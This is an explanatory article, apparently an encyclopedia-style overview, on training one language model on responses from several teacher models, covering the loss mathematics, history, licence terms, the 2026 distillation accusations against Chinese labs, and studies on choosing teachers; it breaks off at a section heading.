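# Training one language model on the responses of several stronger ones

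## What it means to train one model on the answers of several others

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then on examples of the behaviour they want. Other language models now write many of those examples. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, count this synthetic data among the central parts of the training pipeline.

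The model that writes the examples is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. When the student's developer has only the teacher's text, without its weights or token probabilities, the procedure is called response distillation. With two or more teachers, it is called multi-teacher distillation. A recent example is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models. Its developers put five of the six models through a fine-tuning stage on tasks and worked solutions that came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, made by two rival Chinese companies.

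A student model trained on the answers of two good teachers may not pick up the best of both, because the training loss does not specifically reward that.

### The loss on a teacher's response

Take a question x and a teacher's response made of the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student's parameters to make this sum smaller:

loss = − log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

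Here p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token, given the question and the tokens before it. Each term is that token's surprisal, as Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) define it in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* If the student gives the tokens of a three-token response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, the terms are 0.69, 0.11 and 2.30 in natural logarithms, and the unexpected third token makes up about three quarters of the loss. The question's tokens supply context but add no terms, as *SODA* (2026) states. The tokens of a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models write before a final answer, do add terms, so when a thousand tokens of reasoning precede a one-word answer, nearly all of the loss comes from the reasoning.

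At every position, the teacher computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A developer who can read these probabilities can train the student to match them all, which provides a richer signal than the teacher's text alone. The loss at one position is then − Σₖ q(k) log p(k), where q(k) and p(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token k, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which q is 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token.

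The probabilities a model assigns to the options it doesn't choose can carry a lot of information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match a large one's probabilities on images of handwritten digits, but left every 3 out of the training images. The small network could learn about 3s only from the probability the large network assigned to "3" on images of other digits. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers corrected a single bias term, though they tuned that correction on the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat.

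Outside models rarely give this access. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls training with the teacher's probabilities white-box distillation and training on text alone black-box distillation, and notes that a closed model such as GPT-5 permits only the latter. Even a teacher with freely downloadable weights can be awkward to match if its tokenizer, the set of rules that cuts text into tokens, differs from the student's. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the usual matching methods need teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

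Training a student on a teacher's text alone, without the teacher's probabilities, does not change the student's objective. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, observe that the fine-tuning loss, averaged over responses sampled from the teacher, equals the loss against the teacher's whole distribution over responses. A single response gives a less precise estimate of that loss because it is only one draw from the distribution.

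### Two teachers, one average

The simplest way to use several teachers is pooling: put all their responses into one training set without choosing among them. The distribution that best fits the pool is a weighted mixture,

target(y | x) = w₁ f₁(y | x) + w₂ f₂(y | x) + … + wₖ fₖ(y | x)

where fᵢ is teacher i's distribution over responses and wᵢ is that teacher's share of the pool. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive the version with equal shares. The proof is short, and *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) contains a general form of it. Add up the student's distances from each teacher, with weights, and the total equals its distance from the teachers' average plus a term for how far the teachers stand from that average themselves. (Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of mismatch between two distributions.) Training the student cannot alter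 the second term, so only the average matters.

Suppose teacher A answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9, teacher B with probability 0.2, and a developer samples both equally often. Then 55% of the pooled answers are "yes". The student's average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when it also answers "yes" with probability 0.55. Matching A's probability would give a loss of 1.09, and matching B's would give 0.99. The student therefore ends up splitting its answers almost evenly, although A nearly always answers "yes" and B usually answers "no".

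The student's output depends on how it picks its tokens. At low temperature, a setting that favours the most likely option, this student will output "yes" nearly every time. If A's share of the pool drops below 43%, it will output "no" instead. A small change in the proportions of the data can therefore reverse an answer.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a student that samples from the mixture at its natural probabilities cannot score higher on average than the best teacher, because its expected score is an average of the teachers' scores. Sampling at low temperature can let the student exceed this limit. Picking the most likely answer works as a majority vote, which can be more accurate than any single voter when the voters make different mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited data, teachers that all answer the same questions, and a student that can fit any distribution. Real students can't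 fit every distribution. Chi and colleagues built a toy case in which the teacher's distribution over ten outcomes was a mixture of several bell curves and the student could form only one. Fine-tuning on samples spread the student's probability across all ten outcomes. This is thin evidence about language models, but it suggests that a small student might also spread its probability too widely when its teachers disagree.

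In a long response, the first words can show which teacher is writing, which changes the best prediction for what follows. Say A opens 80% of its responses with "Certainly" and B only 5%, and the opening has no bearing on either teacher's answer. Among pooled responses that begin with "Certainly", those from A outnumber those from B by 16 to 1, so the best-fitting probability of "yes" after that word is 0.86. After any other opening it is 0.32, and across all responses it is still 0.55. Older work outside distillation derives this standard property of mixtures. *Mixing Strategies in Data Compression* (2013) and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) both show that each source's weight shifts as the text continues. In theory, then, a student trained on pooled text switches between its teachers' styles, and its own opening words largely determine which one it follows.

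The weights can also depend on the question, as they do in the mixture in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If A supplies only the answers on law and B only those on chemistry, the pool contains no disagreement to average. Routing deliberately creates this situation by choosing whose response to use for each domain or question.

### Three settings that are easy to confuse

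K2-Horizon's teachers are unrelated models from different developers. Such teachers differ in training data, tokenizer and style, and text is often the only thing a student can take from all of them. Yang and colleagues had each of 11 models write solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems in three separate runs. The models ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters and came from families including DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Phi. The main comparison trains a separate student on each teacher's solutions, so the study is mainly about which teacher to pick and only secondarily about mixing them.

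A developer can also make its own teachers. It trains copies of one checkpoint (a saved state of a model) separately on, say, mathematics, instruction following and tool use, then trains a fresh copy to combine their skills. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as increasingly common at the frontier. Each teacher is stronger than the student in its own field but need not be larger. Because the teachers share the student's vocabulary and the developer has all the weights, the student can be trained to match their full probabilities. The developer can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the response and the teacher scores it. According to the paper, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 use the on-policy method, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash use plain fine-tuning on the specialists'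 responses. Each specialist normally answers only in its own field, so a clash like the one between 0.9 and 0.2 should be rare.

A developer can also ask one model the same question many times. The student then learns from a single teacher's distribution, which the extra responses represent more accurately, though the resulting file may look just like a pool from several teachers. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), students that trained on more responses per question from one teacher came closer to the correct answers and hallucinated less. A study that credits a gain to the variety of its teachers therefore needs a control in which the best teacher supplies the same number of responses, because having more text could also explain the gain.

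### From ensembles to language models

Distillation used several teachers from early on. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his collaborators trained one small model to reproduce the outputs of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and Hinton and colleagues credit them with the idea. The 2015 paper from Hinton's group used ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. One network alone classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten 60.8%. The distilled network kept more than 80% of the ensemble's advantage at a tenth of its size. These ten teachers were about as alike as teachers can be, though, and all their probabilities were available, which allowed a choice of averages. Hinton and colleagues mention the arithmetic mean, which is the mixture above and the only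 average that pooled text produces, and the geometric mean, which would put the student of A and B at 0.60.

They also tried using specialist networks for a collection of 100 million images. They started each specialist from the weights of the same generalist, much as developers now start their specialists from a shared checkpoint.

Kim and Rush extended distillation to text generation in 2016, working on machine translation. They trained a teacher, had it translate the whole training set, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. They compared this with training the student to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, using an English–German student with 84 million parameters and a teacher with 221 million. When the student took the most likely word at each step, word-by-word matching added 0.7 points of BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations)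 and training on the teacher's translations added 4.2. With beam search, which considers several candidate translations at once, the gains were 0.1 and 1.4.

Oddly, the poorer signal worked better. Kim and Rush suspect that it let the small model concentrate its probability on fewer translations. On average, the teacher gave its top translation about 1.3% of the probability, whereas the student, after training on such translations, gave its own top choice 16.9%. They used the teacher's top translation rather than a random sample, which also changes the target. If A and B each supplied only their most likely answer, the share of "yes" in the pool would be 0.50, compared with 0.55 under sampling.

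The same method spread to chatbots in 2023. That March, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model for under $500. Many similar models followed, and studies found that they imitated the stronger models' style better than their factual accuracy. Even so, fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses has remained the default. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models distilled from R1.

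Most of that wave used one teacher. Tian, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Answers*, used two, in a method they named TinyLLM. FLAN-T5 XL, with 3 billion parameters, and Llama 2 chat, with 7 billion, wrote explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense and biomedicine. Students of 80, 250 and 780 million parameters then trained on a weighted sum of losses:

loss = loss on the correct answers + α₁ × loss on teacher 1's explanations + α₂ × loss on teacher 2's explanations

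Each question had a prefix identifying the teacher whose explanation the student should produce. Because the prefix is part of the input x, the student can fit each teacher separately, which avoids the averaging problem.

The largest student averaged 73.9% over six datasets, against 64.5% and 59.9% for its teachers. Much of this gain came from the correct answers. The teachers saw the right answer before they explained it, the student also trained on the right answers, and a student of the same size trained on the answers alone reached 70.3%. Adding the weaker teacher probably helped a little. When Tian and colleagues replaced its explanations with extra ones from the stronger teacher, accuracy fell on all six datasets, by between 0.6 and 3.3 points. The largest drop was on BioASQ and amounts to four questions, since each question there is worth about 0.8 points.

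Later methods have kept the separate loss for each teacher. *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) also adds a term that makes the student's final-answer probabilities more similar across the different teachers' reasoning.

### The order of the work

Today, a developer starts by choosing the teachers whose distributions will go into the mixture. The developer then collects and checks their responses, which shifts the mixture's weights, often unintentionally. For example, if "yes" is the right answer to the question put to A and B, and the developer discards every wrong response, A will have written 82% of what remains. The developer next combines the remaining responses into one training set, by pooling or by routing, and trains the student on it. Finally, the developer evaluates the student on both familiar tasks and tasks unlike the training data.

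## Which models' answers may be used, and how much of their reasoning is visible

Before choosing the best teachers, a developer has to know whose responses it may train on and how much of each response the teacher's owner lets customers see. The owners of the strongest closed models forbid customers to build competitors from the output, and they hide most of the reasoning behind it.

### Licences and terms of use

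Models with downloadable weights usually pose the fewest problems. Many come under short permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which set no conditions on the text a model produces. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and stated that users could distil it. Other developers write their own licences. Meta barred users of Llama 2 and Llama 3 from using the output to improve any other language model. It lifted the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the new model's name begin with "Llama". Terms can also become stricter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, reports that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

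Companies that sell access to closed models are stricter. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Its *Business terms* prohibit using output to "develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services", with exceptions that have covered classifiers a customer keeps in-house and fine-tuning on OpenAI's own platform. Anthropic treats distillation by rival laboratories as a breach of its terms, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

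These bans are contract terms. Several AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that a model's output is not copyrighted, so a developer who breaks the terms has not obviously stolen anything.

Small developers have mostly ignored the bans without consequence. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research in 2023 partly because of OpenAI's clause. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried a lot about such clauses in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded during 2024, and as of February 2026 he knew of no action against any smaller developer.

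### What remains when the reasoning is hidden

Open-weight reasoning models show their whole trace because the user runs the model. The owner of a closed model decides how much to show. According to Interconnects, OpenAI does not expose its models' traces by default, and Google hid Gemini's after researchers had already built prominent work on them. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on abuse of its models, Anthropic explains that it now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the original. It adds that summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training.

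The companies have reason to be careful about revealing their models' reasoning traces. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, cite evidence that fine-tuning on only tens of thousands of traces can give a student reasoning ability comparable to its teacher's.

A summary of a teacher's reasoning is a poor substitute for the full trace. Suppose a teacher reasons for 1,000 tokens, but the customer sees only a 100-token summary and the answer. A student trained on that text learns to write about 100 tokens and then answer. Because a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, the student has to reach the answer in roughly a tenth of the teacher's steps. This may not matter on easy questions, but on hard ones the student may learn to write a plausible summary and then guess.

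Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, the customer can see its final answer and any explanation it gives when asked, although an explanation written afterwards may not match how the model reached its answer. When the model works as an agent, its commands and code must also be visible, because the customer's computer has to run them. A closed model can therefore be a useful teacher of programming and tool use even when it would be a weak teacher of mathematics.

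### Rewriting the trace as a defence

Ding and colleagues looked for a compromise between showing the reasoning trace and hiding it. Their method, PART, rewrites the trace in a way meant to let people still follow it while student models learn less from it. It removes self-talk ("Hmm", "Wait", "Let's") and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it.

The first change rests on how fine-tuning works. At each position the student computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The size of the training signal on those scores is given by

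(size of signal)² = Σₖ p(k)² + 1 − 2 p(y)

where p(k) is the student's probability for token k and y is the token the teacher wrote. Take a case with only two possible tokens. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the signal has size 0.14. If it gives that token 0.1, the size is 1.27, nine times as large. Unexpected tokens therefore dominate the training. Ding and colleagues found that words like "Hmm" and "Wait" stayed less probable than the average token throughout training, so they had a large influence on the student despite carrying little of the argument.

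The second change exploits the fact that a person can easily read a lemma before its proof, but a student model that learns to state a conclusion first has to produce it without the intermediate steps.

The researchers trained five students, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, once in their original form and once as rewritten by GPT-4o. They tested the students on mathematics, programming and science questions. Every student's average score was between 6 and 11 points lower with the rewritten traces. The largest student's average fell from 69.76 to 63.65. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, fell from 54.17 to 46.88, a difference of about two problems.

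Even when trained on about 114,000 rewritten traces, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 43.6, below the 49.9 it reached with 17,000 original ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewrote the larger set. Using it would add only about 4% to the cost of running a model like R1. In 31 questionnaires, most participants judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals.

The defence weakens distillation but doesn't prevent it, as the 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of its average score. The results don't include the students' scores before training, so it is hard to tell how much of distillation's benefit the rewriting removed. They also don't include students trained on ordinary summaries, so they don't show how much protection a company would lose by switching from summaries to rewritten traces.

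US security agencies now recommend that AI companies subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation. A developer who collects responses from closed models could therefore be training a student on deliberately weakened text without knowing it.

### The accusations of 2026

The largest known case of using answers from several leading models at once is also a political dispute, and most of the evidence comes from the accusers.

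Soon after R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to Congress, and Google complained of a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its response. Anthropic said all three were after Claude's most distinctive abilities: reasoning as an agent, using tools and writing code.

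In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report named seven laboratories and put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

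The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It covers six companies and four families of American models: Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The advisory's entry on Z.AI, also called Zhipu, concerns GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

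| Company | US model families, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's February report | Exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | not named | over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
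| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Claude, GPT | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | over 13 million | no total |
| StepFun | Claude, GPT | not named | not named |
| Xiaomi | not named | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | not named | not named | no total |

If the agencies are right, all six companies in their advisory learned from at least two American developers' models. The agencies say the companies try to take each model's best capabilities. That would be multi-teacher distillation on a very large scale. But neither the agencies nor Anthropic describes how the companies weighted or combined the responses, so the case offers little evidence about which ways of mixing teachers work.

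The counts also include many exchanges that had purposes other than teaching a model. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. In another project, Zhipu took solutions to cybersecurity exercises from a different American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

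Parts of the advisory fit poorly with the public record. The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude 3.7 (February 2025), GPT-5 (August) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September), which all came out after R1 was released in January 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain some of these entries, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for free download under the Apache 2.0 licence.

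The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, to build K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days. The dates make it implausible that K3 owes most of its abilities to Fable, but they don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's responses, which can take only days.

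The advisory repeated the accusation in September, but Anthropic's own report that month does not support it. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or more powerful related models, and it identifies Zhipu as the laboratory that tried Fable. It says the customer requests Moonshot passed on went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models.

These claims matter to developers who have never used a closed model. If Kimi K3 learned from Claude, then K2-Horizon, which trained on Kimi K3's responses, has learned from Claude indirectly, whatever Moonshot's licence permits. If K2-Horizon's other main teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, learned from the same American models, the two teachers may share more mistakes than models from rival companies normally would, and using both may help less than it seems to.

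### The replies

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) add, in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, that the agencies published no evidence. Readers of the public advisory do indeed have no way to check its lists. Anthropic gives more detail. It says it traced each February campaign through technical records, including some that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't inspect those records either.

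The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published in June.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of a double standard, with some merit. Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison shows why Anthropic gets limited sympathy, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place.

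### How much distillation explains

American officials say distillation accounts for much of China's progress. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of these companies' development strategy, and say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but its report includes no figures.

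On the day of the February accusations, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have a noticeable effect on its next model. He took the cases of Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. He agreed that this much text could meaningfully improve a model but doubted that it was a crucial factor in what these laboratories could do.

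He had two main reasons. First, responses from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, so using them to build a better model is itself a research problem. Second, the best models depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its own attempts, and another model's attempts can't replace these. In his view, Chinese laboratories have published enough to show that they do this well. Their use of their own specialist models as teachers, which Xie and colleagues describe for GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, also supports this view.

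The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about scale. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its whole February total. On Lambert's assumption about length, Alibaba's exchanges would hold 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though many may have been shorter or served other purposes. His argument about reinforcement learning holds up better, but Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments for reinforcement learning, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge answers. A closed model can speed up a rival's reinforcement learning in this way without supplying the attempts.

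None of these numbers measures what the distilled text contributed. Measuring that would require training two versions of the same model, with and without the text, which only the accused companies could do. The evidence so far supports the claim that several of them used American models heavily, but it doesn't prove that their progress mostly comes from doing so. Even Kratsios wrote in an April memo that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

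### Proposed laws

Congress is considering several bills. Two Republican members introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the House in April. It concerns the extraction of closed, American-owned models by foreign adversaries. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would create a public list of offenders, authorise sanctions and allow the government to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). Senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act, which has a similar aim, in August.

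Neither had become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the House bill. The administration had not used the Entity List against distillation by mid-October either, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), although Zhipu was already on the list.

Legislating is difficult because the same technique is everyday practice. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the House bill but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. A more modest bill from October, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the US standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson,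 2026) notes that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models.

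## Picking teachers that suit the student

A smaller or weaker teacher often produces a better student than the permitted teacher with the best test scores, which is the one developers usually choose. The clearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained five students on each of 11 teachers in turn.

### Eleven teachers, five students

The five students had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. All were base models, trained on raw text but not yet as assistants. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of each student on one teacher's 5,000 traces, and repeated this for each of the teacher's three runs. They measured the percentage of problems the student solved on four maths tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500), with four attempts per problem. The table gives the averages for eight of the teachers.

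| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235 | 91.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 85.2 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 27.1 |
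| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30 | 92.3 | 77.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 26.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 72.7 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 18.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 | 82.5 | 74.6 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 34.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |

Qwen-3-8B is a better teacher for Qwen-2.5-7B than DeepSeek-R1, which has about 80 times as many parameters. GPT-OSS-120B scores almost six points higher than Qwen-3-8B on the tests, but the student trained on its responses scores 11 points lower than the one trained on Qwen-3-8B's.

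A Spearman correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across the five students, the correlation between a teacher's size and its student's score averaged 0.01, and the correlation between the teacher's own score and its student's averaged 0.23. The OpenThoughts project had also found in 2025 that a weaker teacher can produce a stronger student.

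*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. The more accurate teachers still did not reliably produce the more accurate students, so wrong answers in the training data don't explain this.

The low correlations don't mean that a teacher's ability is irrelevant. Every teacher in the grid is a capable reasoning model, with a score between 71 and 92, so the correlations don't show how a weak model would do. The teachers also rank in roughly the same order for each student. Using QwQ-32B for all five students would have lost at most 1.2 points per student compared with the best teacher for each. The evidence that some models are better teachers in general is at least as clear as the evidence that each student needs its own teacher.

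### The capacity gap

One explanation for the failures of strong teachers is a capacity gap, where the teacher's reasoning is too long or too intricate for a small student to reproduce. Researchers saw a similar problem in image classifiers years before anyone distilled chatbots.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on ten students, using solutions to 7,500 maths problems. The first comparison was between the long traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short solutions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. The second was between a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The table shows the difference in the student's average score on five maths tests.

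| Student | Long traces minus short ones | Large teacher minus small one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Long traces hurt every student of 3 billion parameters or fewer and helped every larger one. The teacher's size had a weaker effect, which disappeared once students reached 3 billion parameters, and several of the differences are tiny. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

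A student's existing knowledge seems to matter as well as its size, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues found that mixing long traces with short solutions helped somewhat. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, compared with 43.4 on short solutions alone and 40.3 on long traces alone.

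Yang and colleagues' grid is consistent with the capacity gap in one respect. The two largest students do better with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher than with Qwen-3-8B, by 2.5 and 1.6 points, while the three smaller ones do better with Qwen-3-8B, by about 5 points each.

The two studies have conflicting results on trace length. Yang and colleagues' smallest student, with 3 billion parameters, did best when trained on Qwen-3-8B's traces, which averaged over 10,000 tokens, and did badly when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's, which averaged about 2,600. The difference may come from training, since Yang and colleagues went through the data ten times with that student, while Li and colleagues went through theirs twice. A small student may be able to learn long reasoning if it sees the examples enough times.

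Outside maths, long reasoning can do more damage. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) describes students that learned to diagnose faults from 11 teachers' explanations. The nine teachers whose explanations averaged 725 characters or fewer all produced working students, while the two above 1,200 characters produced students that collapsed. Nine of the 11 teachers had full test scores, and these had a correlation of −0.07 with their students' results. The three highest-scoring teachers produced the students that ranked 7th, 1st and 10th. But the students also trained on 2,400 labelled examples, which probably made the teachers' effects harder to tell apart.

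### Measuring fit before training

Testing every teacher by training the student on its responses takes a lot of compute. Yang and colleagues needed about 56 GPU-hours to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter student once. Several groups have therefore looked for a number that developers can calculate from a sample of each teacher's responses to help them choose.

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of ordinary chatbots, had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. Llama-3.1-70B was a better teacher than Llama-3.1-405B, and Gemma-2-9b was better than Gemma-2-27b for almost every student. GPT-4 came last in a separate comparison of seven teachers, perhaps because its answers were short and the automatic judge preferred long ones.

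Xu and colleagues reasoned that a good response should be of high quality and also easy for the student to absorb. Their score was

score = reward / (1 + 3 × loss)

where the reward is a quality rating from another model and the loss is the student's average loss on the responses before training. The score had a correlation of 0.89 with the students' results. The best reward model alone already reached 0.87, so the student's side of the formula added very little.

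Later work on reasoning shows that the teacher with the lowest loss isn't always the best one. A low loss means that the student can already predict the text well, so it may learn little from it. In Yang and colleagues' data for Qwen-2.5-7B, Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest average surprisal, 0.55 per token, and the student trained on them scored 47.6. The student scored 52.0 when trained on Qwen-3-8B's traces, which had a surprisal of 0.65, but only 40.7 when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's, which had a surprisal of 1.24. Moderate surprisal seems to work best, but it isn't enough to identify the best teacher. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same surprisal, 0.82 and 0.83, but their students' scores differed by nearly five points.

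### The rank-surprisal ratio

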